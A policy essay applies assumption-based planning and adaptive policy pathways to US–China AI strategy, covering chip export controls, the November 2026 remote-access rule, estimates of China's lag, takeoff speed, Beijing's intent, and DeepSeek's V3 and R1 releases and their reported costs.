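# Adaptive policy pathways and signposts for US–China AI strategy

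## What adaptive planning means for US–China AI strategy

Adaptive planning is a way of making policy when planners cannot predict events well enough to choose one course and keep to it. They write down the beliefs a policy depends on, decide in advance what to watch to see whether those beliefs still hold, and prepare the policy that would come next. The approach grew out of military planning in the United States and water management in the Netherlands. In US–China AI strategy, those beliefs are about which country leads, how fast AI will improve and what the other government wants.

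The United States, for example, bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China to keep an edge in AI, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The ban makes most sense if the American lead is large and China cannot soon close it, either by making comparable chips or by obtaining American ones another way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expressed a similar belief in November 2026. Chinese firms had ordered few H200s, the most advanced chip that Nvidia may sell them under licence, because they were trying to build their own, but he thought they were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

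Suppose he is wrong, and Chinese factories can make comparable chips in two years. The ban would then delay China only a little, while American firms would still lose sales and Chinese buyers would still have a reason to fund domestic suppliers. Washington could respond by pressing allies to withhold chipmaking equipment, spending more to protect its laboratories from theft, or bargaining for limits on both sides while it still has something to offer. Each of these takes months or years to arrange. A government that considers them only after the belief has failed will have lost much of the time in which they could help.

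It also needs a way to notice the failure, and H200 orders are a poor guide on their own. Low order numbers fit Bessent's reading, but Washington would also see them if Chinese chips had become good enough or if Beijing had told its companies not to buy. Better evidence would come from the performance and output of Chinese factories, the hardware that leading Chinese developers use, and how many months they take to match each new American model.

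Rented computing power can illustrate the basic terms of adaptive planning. *Assumption-Based Planning*, a RAND report by Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's current plans. American planners might assume that Chinese developers cannot obtain enough advanced chips to catch up. But those developers can also rent chips in data centres abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that such renting could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. That share would be a signpost, an observable quantity that planners watch because it bears on the assumption. A trigger is the value at which they act or hold a formal review, such as a hypothetical one-fifth.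 A pathway is the sequence of policies, such as banning chip shipments, then restricting rentals, then trying something else if Chinese developers still get the computing power they need.

Washington turned to rentals in November 2026. The timing suggests that a scandal prompted this more than any threshold did. The week before, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company. US authorities were investigating Megaspeed over the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China.

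### Deep uncertainty and ordinary risk

A car insurer does not know which customers will crash, but its actuaries can use past claims to agree on roughly how many crashes to expect and what premium will cover them. This is ordinary risk, where the outcome is unknown but people agree on the probabilities.

RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines uncertainty as deep when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the main forces in a system relate to one another, what probabilities to use, or how to value the possible outcomes. Any one of these conditions is enough, and US–China AI strategy meets all three.

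Supporters of export controls hold that fewer American chips mean slower Chinese AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has repeatedly argued that the United States would gain from letting Nvidia sell more in China. A better count of chip shipments would not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what the shipments cause.

Forecasters can't base probabilities on past cases, because no country has yet built an AI that everyone accepts as matching people across intellectual work. On values, two men who have held the post of White House AI "czar" disagree about how to weigh the dangers. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who took the post in October 2026, has rejected calls to pause development, arguing that other countries will carry on. His predecessor, David Sacks, has backed the idea of a slowdown, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence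 chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

When evidence is thin, a government has more trouble than an individual choosing the policy with the best expected result. An individual can always assign a probability to a belief and act on it, but officials who must act together hold different probabilities, and a small change in the probability may change which policy is preferred. RAND therefore recommends looking for "robust" policies, which do acceptably well across many plausible futures, rather than the best policy for a single forecast. Better protection against the theft of AI models is a fair candidate. It costs money and slows researchers down, but it has value whether China is one year behind or eight. A chip ban designed for an eight-year gap could do badly if the gap is one year.

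RAND developed assumption-based planning, a five-step method, while helping the US Army with Army 21, an exercise that looked up to thirty years ahead. The Army had been projecting trends forward, but Dewar and colleagues argued that trends lose their predictive power when the future is very uncertain, as it was after the Soviet collapse. They started with an organisation's existing assumptions and asked which could fail. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) later offered the method to business managers and engineers as well. In the Netherlands, new national climate scenarios in 2006 forced officials to revise regulations and plans based on the old ones. Dutch researchers proposed first asking under what conditions a policy fails (how much sea-level rise a dike can take, for example), and then asking when those conditions might arrive. They later developed dynamic adaptive policy pathways,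 which map the sequences of policies open to a planner, and the Dutch Delta Programme adopted the approach for flood protection and water supply.

Adaptive planning does not transfer simply from water management to AI, because a rival government, unlike a river, may try to deceive the people measuring it. The RAND team, working for an army, considered this risk and wanted signposts that were unambiguous and not the result of deliberate deception. They also admitted that nothing in the short term could prove a planning method effective, and settled for asking whether planners found it useful. This standard is modest, so any claim that the method will work for AI should be cautious.

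### The vocabulary of AI and chips

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though writers set different thresholds. Superintelligence, in its technical sense, is an AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. The US government now uses the phrase differently. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* explains. An "SI chip" in a Commerce Department notice is therefore an ordinary AI chip, and the label does not indicate how capable the technology has become.

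Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Analysts usually measure a country's lead in months, and the value of that lead depends heavily on how long takeoff lasts. A six-month lead may matter little if takeoff lasts ten years, but if takeoff lasts three months, the leading country could finish before the other starts.

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. US export rules set their chip thresholds partly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the rate at which a chip can carry out operations multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The rules forbid exports to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a newer generation than the H200.

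Training produces model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training, so they are the obvious target for theft. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a rival gain some of the stronger model's ability through ordinary use of the service, without access to its weights. Even a chip ban that kept every chip at home could not protect a country's lead by itself, because the lead could still shrink through theft, publication or distillation.

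### A posture is a set of separate settings

A country's posture toward its rival consists of at least five choices. It decides which chips the rival's companies may buy or rent. It decides who may use its own AI models and whether developers may publish the weights. It also decides how much security to require at its laboratories, how much information to share about accidents and dangers, and whether to accept limits that bind both countries. A government can tighten one of these policies while loosening another, although commentators often treat them as a single choice between competing and cooperating.

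The United States did so within a week in November 2026. On Monday the 16th the Commerce Department filed its rule on remote access, the renting of computing power in someone else's data centre. The rule took effect on Thursday the 19th, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China now need a licence for the chips involved. Sellers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

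That same Thursday, Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year. Bessent said the two agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He said competition had "nothing to do" with it. Chinese state media described a looser position, in which Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Policy on information sharing had already changed in September, when the two presidents agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

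Even the chip setting has parts that can move separately. The November rule restricted rentals while leaving Chinese companies free to seek licensed H200s.

Separate policies can still affect one another, however. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the remote-access rule. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. If so, concern for diplomacy delayed a decision about chips. Planners have to allow for such effects, but they need not change every policy after each surprise. If Chinese chips turn out better than expected, that is evidence about export controls, not a reason to close a line of communication about accidents.

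### Who controls the settings

In Washington, Congress supplies the legal authority over chips, chiefly through the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the rules and handles licences. The president can override officials and departments, and the departments do not always agree. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS described its November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual wording for an agency to use about its own rule. The law firm WilmerHale took the wording as a sign of a split inside the government in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Bessent had complained publicly that Commerce was late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed.

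The same lawyers note that BIS had earlier advised that export regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had pressed Congress to pass a law on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. BIS has now acted without that law. A regulation is faster than a statute, but a court may find that this one goes beyond what Congress authorised. The House has passed a bill that would extend controls to remote access, and senators have proposed others, including one to let Congress review licences for advanced chips. A plan to tighten chip controls at some future trigger should therefore also specify who must approve the change.

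Other settings have no such clear owner. In October 2026 Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and others. The members he named come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and none come from the two departments that had quarrelled over chips. The group, which was not set up as a regulator, answers to the president and his chief of staff. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and the role the government should play, and its charter covers how the government learns of breaches and hacks, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*.

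It is harder for outsiders to see how Beijing divides responsibility for AI policy. Xi sets the general line and speaks for China on AI safety at summits. The Ministry of Commerce administers China's own export controls, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, vets generative AI services offered to the public. The press reported the dispute between the US Treasury and Commerce departments, but it rarely reports disputes between these Chinese bodies. American planners will therefore struggle to tell a settled Chinese policy from one ministry's position, so it is risky to base plans on any assumption about what Beijing wants.

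Private companies make many of the decisions in both countries. Congress has passed no law broadly regulating AI development. Several AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026 that provides for internal and external reviews of their work, but it is voluntary. Some states, including California, require a degree of transparency. Within those limits, American labs largely choose when to release a model, whether to publish its weights, and how much to spend on protecting them. They could also slow down. Sacks told their leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". Chipmakers are similarly free to refuse a customer. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, well over a year before the remote-access rule.

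Chinese developers make their own choices about hardware and publication. In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had built their latest models with Blackwell chips. The claim rests on his own research and needs confirmation. If the claim is right, these companies got around the chip ban through a gap that Washington had failed to close. Singh also cites a source at a leading Chinese laboratory who said that developers there now worry about an American ban on Chinese open-weight models.

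## The assumptions a national AI strategy rests on

Assumption-based planning starts with an existing plan, and the analyst looks for ways it could fail. James Dewar, the RAND report's first author, explains the method's five steps in his 2002 book using the example of a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio.

The analyst first lists what the plan assumes, which is that both people are free on Friday, the patio has a table, the weather will be warm and the car will start. Second, she picks out the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change in the plan, and vulnerable if plausible events could falsify it within the period the plan covers. If the dinner is a first date, the other person's availability is both. Third, she chooses a signpost for each of these assumptions, such as the weather forecast that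 morning. Fourth, she looks for shaping actions, which make a wanted assumption more likely to hold, such as taking an unreliable car to the garage. Fifth, she looks for hedging actions, which prepare for an assumption's failure, such as asking a neighbour about borrowing their car, which must be done before Friday to be of use.

A load-bearing assumption is one whose failure would require a change of plans. Dewar and colleagues called such assumptions "important" in 1993. The US Army's assumption that it would fight alongside the forces of other nations was not important in this sense, even though the Army had spent a great deal preparing to do so, because its operations would stay the same if it had to fight a war alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the Army's concept of operations depended on it. In AI, American companies care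 whether their models top a particular benchmark, but no export rule needs to change if they slip to second for a month. Bessent's belief that Chinese chipmakers are years behind is important, because the chip ban makes much less sense without it.

How vulnerable an assumption is depends on how far ahead the plan looks. Any assumption can fail given enough time, so planners have to fix a time horizon before they can judge which ones are safe. Dewar and colleagues warn that technologists often underestimate how quickly change can come. A planner who thinks Chinese chips are unlikely to match Nvidia's by 2028 would be rash to rule it out by 2036.

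The most important assumptions are often unwritten. The RAND team read the Army's draft concept for future warfare, interviewed its drafters, and agreed with them on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Of the examples it published, the team thought only the implicit ones were arguably important. Dewar recalls that in 1987 his team noticed that a proposed doctrine took for granted an American lead in sophisticated long-range weapons. This was reasonable at the time but not certain, and the Army changed the doctrine to address the importance of keeping that lead, which the United States went on to do. An American lead in AI is the same kind of assumption, although far more people now dispute it.

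Officials may also leave an assumption out on purpose. For example, an administration that tells voters it is winning will not want to publish a plan for what to do if it loses. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to review these assumptions anyway, in private if necessary.

### Reading a strategy for its assumptions

Plans rarely state their assumptions, so Dewar and colleagues suggest looking for sentences about what the organisation will do and asking what the world would have to be like for that to be the right choice. This is most useful when the organisation could reasonably have chosen otherwise. An army that writes "We will stress offensive operations" must believe something about its enemy or its own strengths, whereas a promise to produce the highest quality soldiers reveals very little because any army would want that.

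Predictions that use "will" should be treated the same way. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, want the United States to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China as well as sales of chips. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), a digest of its work on Chinese AI, summarises their reasoning: "curtailing semiconductor production will limit what it can produce for years to come". This prediction assumes that Chinese toolmakers will be unable to replace the foreign machines for years, and that allied governments will keep withholding theirs. The policy is also only worthwhile if the number of advanced chips a country has still largely determines how good its AI is. None of these assumptions appears in the quoted sentence, but all three are load-bearing, because Washington would have to rethink the policy if any of them failed.

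The word "must" also deserves questioning, because it presents a choice as a necessity. Drafters who write that America must reach AGI first are assuming that second place is much worse than first, even if the gap is a few months, and that the winner would have time to use its lead. They are probably also assuming that China is trying to reach AGI.

*America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 reflects an approach that assumes a decisive race with Beijing and therefore calls for maximum acceleration and the denial of chips. Defenders of the plan could reply that chip controls also make sense in a long contest with no finish line. To settle whether the plan rests on this assumption, an analyst would need what Dewar and colleagues call a weight-of-evidence argument, showing where the plan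 depends on a decisive race, how it would suffer if there were none, and whether its drafters discussed what to do in that case.

### Three questions and eight worlds

*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, *Foreign Affairs*, 2026) reduces the hidden assumptions in American AI strategy to three questions. Will AI progress accelerate toward superintelligence, or level off for an extended period? Will breakthroughs be easy to copy, or will catching up be slow and expensive? Is China racing for the frontier, or does it expect to imitate American breakthroughs later and sell them cheaply? Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds. Jake Sullivan was President Biden's national security adviser when the United States introduced its October 2022 chip controls, and Tal Feldman formerly built AI systems for the government.

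The stakes are highest in the world where superintelligence is achievable, copying is hard and China is racing. Sullivan and Feldman think Washington might then have to consider a new Manhattan Project, with public money, heavy secrecy and perhaps new legal powers. Washington would also tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them, and protect model weights and data centres against theft and sabotage. A joint limit on development would be plausible, since neither government wants to lose control of such a system, but fragile, because each side would gain so much by cheating.

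If copying were easy and the other assumptions stayed the same, a single national project would make little sense, because China would soon have whatever it built. Washington would still spend heavily on research, but it would put much more effort into preparing for the technology's spread, with better defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Chip controls would be essentially useless if China had built its own alternative to American chips, but they could still slow it somewhat if it was catching up by theft or distillation. The two governments would also have a stronger shared reason to keep the technology from terrorists and rogue states, so Sullivan and Feldman think a deal could be more viable than in the first scenario.

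If AI is easy to copy and progress also levels off, the United States and China would compete over whose systems the rest of the world uses. In that case, Sullivan and Feldman would have the United States finance data centres abroad and license or publish safe versions of important models. Secrecy would achieve little, and in extreme cases export controls might even slow the spread of American systems without stopping China from replicating the technology.

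Publishing a powerful model might be sensible in the last of these worlds and disastrous in the first. Some policies, such as funding basic research, attracting talent and expanding the energy supply, are useful in nearly all eight. Sullivan and Feldman recommend that officials choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then check which policies would do harm if that choice proved wrong and which they could reverse. They also want officials to have a plan ready for every world and intelligence agencies to update the odds of each.

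They accept that reality will fall between their binary answers. China may invest in the frontier half-heartedly, for example, and copying may be only somewhat hard. The simplification seems worth it because it helps a planner notice beliefs she would otherwise leave untested, and she can refine the questions later. But it hides some important differences. "Easy to copy" covers both a China with its own advanced chips and a China that distils American models, and these call for different responses.

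### How large the lead is and how easily China can close it

A strategy that relies on an American lead in AI assumes that the lead exists and that China cannot close it quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the frontier by about four months. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief puts the gap between the two countries at two to three months, down from an assumed lead of more than a year.

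Neither of the first two figures measures the distance between the United States and China. Epoch sorts models by whether anyone can download them, which is a reasonable proxy for country because Chinese companies have published many strong models while the leading American laboratories mostly keep theirs closed. However, this leaves out closed Chinese models such as ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most widely used chatbots in China. American laboratories also have models in development that nobody outside can test. The British figure covers only hacking, and a country can be close behind in hacking while lagging further in, say, scientific research.

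Both figures also compare finished models, so they are weak evidence of what a country can do with them. A developer with few chips may match a rival's test score, but it could not serve as many users, run as many copies of the model for research, or try as many designs for the next one. CNAS analysts hold that export controls have left China short of compute. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, adds that the shortage forces Chinese companies to choose between improving their models now and preparing for further sanctions.

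Spending is a rough guide to the gap in compute between the US and China. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion in AI spending for 2026, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. For China a year earlier, RAND reported an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups and tens of billions of dollars from private companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. The years and categories differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the compute gap is probably much wider than a few months' lag in test scores would suggest.

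Good engineering partly explains how China could be so close with so much less, as DeepSeek's efficient models suggested. Distillation may also contribute. Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum of CNAS describe campaigns by Chinese developers to gain unauthorised access to American models and extract their capabilities. If much of China's progress comes this way, the four-month lag partly measures how fast Chinese companies copy. A company that depends on copying can stay close behind but can't easily overtake, and it would fall back if American companies stopped offering their best models to the public. If most of the progress is home-grown, China could take the lead after one good idea or one large delivery of chips. The lag is consistent with both explanations, so a planner also needs to know its cause.

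Suppose the plan assumes a lead China cannot easily close. A shaping action would be to detect and block distillation, which Remler and Hayum think is possible at several points along the AI supply chain. A hedging action would be to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, as Jacob Stokes's CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends. Il Quotidiano del Sud's *Se Cina vincesse corsa all'Ia?* (2026) reports Stokes's argument that for decades American intelligence agencies have not been organised to collect technological secrets systematically. Recruiting and training people for that would take years, so a government that waited until it had lost the lead would start far too late.

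### What a short lead is worth

The value of a short lead depends strongly on the speed of takeoff. Suppose takeoff lasts T months for the leading country, and the other country follows the same path at the same speed, L months behind. While both are in takeoff, the follower trails by L/T of the path. With a four-month lead and a five-year takeoff, the gap is one-fifteenth of the path, and the two countries' systems would be hard to tell apart.

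The two countries might not move at the same speed, though. Once AI systems do most of the research, a country with fewer chips can run fewer of these systems. If the leader starts L months ahead and its takeoff lasts T months, a follower that is half as fast needs 2T months and finishes L + T months after the leader. With a takeoff of one year, a four-month lead at the start becomes a sixteen-month lead by the end. Copying would narrow the gap, since a follower that could steal or distil each new system would never fall far behind. The value of a short lead therefore depends on compute and security as well as on the speed of takeoff.

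Sources disagree about whether to expect a fast takeoff. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that many leaders of frontier laboratories believe AI will keep improving at a predictable rate as developers add data and compute. If they are right, he writes, superintelligence could arrive within three to five years. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* is more sceptical. It argues that lasting dominance requires a breakthrough the leader can defend, and that even many optimistic researchers increasingly doubt that AI will start improving itself faster than people can improve it. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that benchmark leads change hands monthly and bring no durable advantage.

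The point about benchmarks is good evidence about the present but weaker evidence about takeoff, because people still direct most AI research and the theory concerns what happens when they no longer do. Planners would learn more from measurements of how much research AI systems already do.

A country that won a fast takeoff would still have to put its AI to use. CNAS's Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because its owner would have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence at a cost competitive with other ways of getting them. Factories and military equipment take years to build, and a lead of sixteen months may run out before they are ready. The argument is weaker for cyber operations, where a better system might be usable within days.

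American policy seems to rest on both fast and slow takeoff. The talk of a decisive race makes most sense if takeoff is fast, because a short lead would otherwise matter little. But the government's procedures are too slow for that and make sense only if takeoff is gradual. Trump's Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to write its report, and a three-month takeoff could begin and end before the report was due. I doubt that anyone chose this combination, and listing the assumptions should bring such cases to light.

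If a planner assumes a slow takeoff, a shaping action would be to slow development deliberately so that safety work can keep up. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States could do this alone if China were not racing, but would need an agreement with Beijing if it were. A hedging action would be to draft emergency orders now under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president regulate industry for national defence, so that lawyers could debate the wording before the orders are needed.

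### Whether Beijing is racing

If China is not racing, the United States can move much more slowly. In Sullivan and Feldman's scenario where superintelligence is achievable, copying is difficult and China is not racing, Washington needs no Manhattan Project and can hold back its own developers for safety. A government would take needless risks if it wrongly assumed there was a race, and might lose if it wrongly assumed there was none.

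In CNAS's report, Stokes considers four interpretations of China's approach and concludes that it is a messy, still-developing mixture of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide the Chinese AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and it may never do so.

Much of the evidence against a race comes from Chinese leaders' stated goals. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, and that AGI is not their goal. RAND reports economic targets: an AI industry worth $100 billion by 2030, and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries. According to Il Quotidiano del Sud, the current Five-Year Plan refers only to exploring paths toward AGI.

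Other analysts see more ambition in China's official documents. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Beijing and several provinces began building AGI into local initiatives in 2020, and the State Council, China's cabinet, adopted targets linked to AGI in August 2025. On this reading, the Communist Party wants both frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption, and expects each to help the other. Chan's evidence about adoption therefore does not rule out a race, but the documents do not prove one either, because a target in a plan does not show how much money or compute will go toward it.

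Some of the disagreement is about what AGI means. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a nationwide Chinese move toward AI in robots, drones and vehicles, which its supporters regard as a path to AGI. Most American laboratories expect to get there with large language models. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* argues that if Beijing does decide to race, it will not rush to build the kind of system American laboratories have in mind. American analysts who watched only for very large language-model training runs could therefore miss a Chinese push through robotics.

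The chip shortage makes China's intent even harder to judge. While short of compute, China would build efficient models, copy American ones and concentrate on applications whether or not it wanted to race. With many more chips, it would put them into large training runs if it wanted to race; otherwise, it would use most of them to serve customers. How Chinese companies use new chips is therefore better evidence of China's intent than what they do during a shortage.

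Chinese analysts face the same problem in reverse, and some have settled on an answer. An article in China-US Focus treats a series of American presidential orders, from Trump's first term to July 2025, as one continuing strategy for leadership in AGI. *Beyond the AI race*, from Tsinghua University's security studies centre (CISS), contrasts two visions of AI's future. In one, AI is mainly a strategic asset, and export controls and alliances decide who has access to it. Readers who accept this account have reason to see the chip rules as an attempt to hold China back whatever it does. They would then favour building a domestic chip industry even if they had no interest in AGI, and American officials might take that industry as proof of a race.

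For a plan that assumes China is not racing, talks can serve as a shaping action. Stokes recommends diplomatic channels on AI with AGI on the agenda, where American officials could explain which Chinese actions would alarm them and hear the same in return. His proposed scenario exercise, which would test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, is a hedging action. The two can interfere with each other, because Beijing will notice American hedges and may draw its own conclusions about American intent. Stokes analyses options ranging from diplomacy to military strikes, and after a *South China Morning Post* headline about the strikes, he had to explain on X that analysing an option is different from recommending it.

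### When the assumptions depend on each other

One objection to the framework is that its three questions are not independent. American policy affects how easily China can catch up, and it may affect whether China tries. Sullivan and Feldman concede both points. They also expect China to switch to racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence, so a world in which America gets there unchallenged might not last long.

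Beijing has more reason to race for superintelligence if it thinks superintelligence is within reach, so planners who estimated the two chances separately would prepare too little for the most dangerous case, in which both are true. Suppose, using invented numbers, that planners give superintelligence a 50 per cent chance of being within reach and a Chinese race a 50 per cent chance as well. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 25 per cent. But if the chance of a race is 80 per cent when superintelligence is within reach and 20 per cent when it isn't, the overall chance of a race is still 50 per cent, while the chance of both rises to 40 per cent. The chance of the comfortable case, with superintelligence within reach and no Chinese race, falls from 25 per cent to 10.

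Chip controls are the hardest case. They slow China's progress by limiting its compute, which supports the assumption that catching up is hard. But they also give Chinese policymakers an incentive to build a self-reliant chip supply chain, as Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* points out, and that could eventually make catching up easier. They may also affect the direction of research, since ChinaTalk describes Chinese interest in AGI as a bottom-up movement that grew partly out of the compute shortage.

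American policy cannot fully explain China's interest in AGI, though. The local AGI initiatives that the Jamestown Foundation describes began two years before the October 2022 controls. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, reported in July 2022 that China's national strategy already included the pursuit of "general AI". The controls may have strengthened this interest but did not create it, so lifting them might not end it.

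Assumption-based planning needs some adjustment to handle this. In their Army work, Dewar and colleagues concentrated on assumptions about things the Army had little or no control over. Chinese intent depends partly on what Washington does, so a planner should include American policy in the assumption. "China will not race" becomes "China will not race if we restrict chipmaking equipment", and she can then ask whether the revised assumption is still plausible. She should also check every shaping action against the other two assumptions before recommending it.

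Dewar's book makes a related point, that a new strategy can bring new assumptions. In his example, a manufacturer responds to a competitor's cheaper product by rebuilding its factory in a novel way. This deals with the competitor but depends on equipment arriving on time and interest rates staying stable, neither of which mattered before. A ban on chipmaking equipment would likewise add the assumption that the delay to Chinese chipmaking is worth more than the extra effort the ban provokes. The ban's supporters should say how they would know if that were false.

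## The DeepSeek releases as a test of US assumptions

In late 2024, many American officials and investors believed that Chinese laboratories were far behind, that training a leading model took a very large budget, and that chip controls were holding China back. These beliefs supported one another, because if only developers with huge budgets and plenty of advanced chips could compete, a country short of chips would stay behind. Then DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, released two models within about a month that cast doubt on all three beliefs.

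### What DeepSeek released and what it cost

DeepSeek published V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company reported that training took 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour) on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with US export rules. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the training cost was $5.576 million.

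V3's design kept the number of GPU hours needed for training low. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each word or word fragment, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with eight-bit numbers, which made training faster and saved memory.

The $5.576 million covers only the final training run and, as DeepSeek stated, excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Because the figure is GPU-hours multiplied by a rental price, it also excludes salaries and whatever the company paid for its chips. In the last stage of training, DeepSeek distilled reasoning ability into V3 from one of its R1 models, but the cost table has no entry for training that model. If the company spent four GPU-hours on experiments for every GPU-hour of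 the final run, the computing alone would have cost about $28 million. That ratio is hypothetical because DeepSeek did not report how much computing its experiments used, and the total depends heavily on that number.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The company started from the base version of V3 and trained it by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and a program marked them. Each answer's score was its mark minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 answers are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the right ones. A first model, R1-Zero, learned only in this way, and its score on the AIME, a mathematics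 competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares the finished model with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME against o1's 79.2, and its programming contest rating was 2,029 against o1's 2,061. It did worse on graduate-level science questions (71.5 against 75.7 per cent) and much worse on a test of obscure facts (30.1 against 47.0). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 is hard to access from mainland China.

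The peer-reviewed version, published in *Nature* in September 2025, gave the first cost figure for R1, $294,000 for 147,000 GPU-hours on H800s. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that this was in addition to the roughly $6 million for V3. Headlines such as CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* therefore gave only the price of the last step. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* unfairly compared that price with what OpenAI's chief executive had said about the cost of training whole foundation models.

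Subbarao Kambhampati, one of the *Nature* referees, said that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so others could verify and improve its algorithms, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The cost figures are still DeepSeek's own, and peer review, though a good way to check a method, is a poor way to check a company's accounts.

Investors reacted a week after R1 came out. On 27 January, Nvidia lost $593 billion of its market value, more than double the previous record one-day loss for any company, according to StratNews Global's *Nvidia Sees Historic $593 Billion Drop Amid DeepSeek Disruption*. Its shares fell 17 per cent, and Fortune (2025) reported heavy losses at the chip companies Broadcom and TSMC too. By then DeepSeek's free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store.

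### How well the beliefs held up

If "far behind" meant years, R1 refuted the belief that Chinese laboratories were far behind, at least in mathematics and programming. *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* (Ball, 2025) pointed out that DeepSeek was the first company to match o1 publicly, ahead of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was less impressed, writing that DeepSeek had come close to American models that were seven to ten months older (quoted in Kowatek, *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working*). In both accounts, the United States was still months ahead.

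The DeepSeek releases weakened the belief about budgets, though costs fell less than the headlines suggested. According to a comment on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Amodei said that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The fair comparison is therefore between tens of millions and DeepSeek's figure of about six million. Some of that difference would have appeared anyway, because better algorithms and chips make a given level of ability cheaper over time. McKay, in *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek’s Advances “Expected”*, reports Amodei's view that DeepSeek's gains were in line with this trend.

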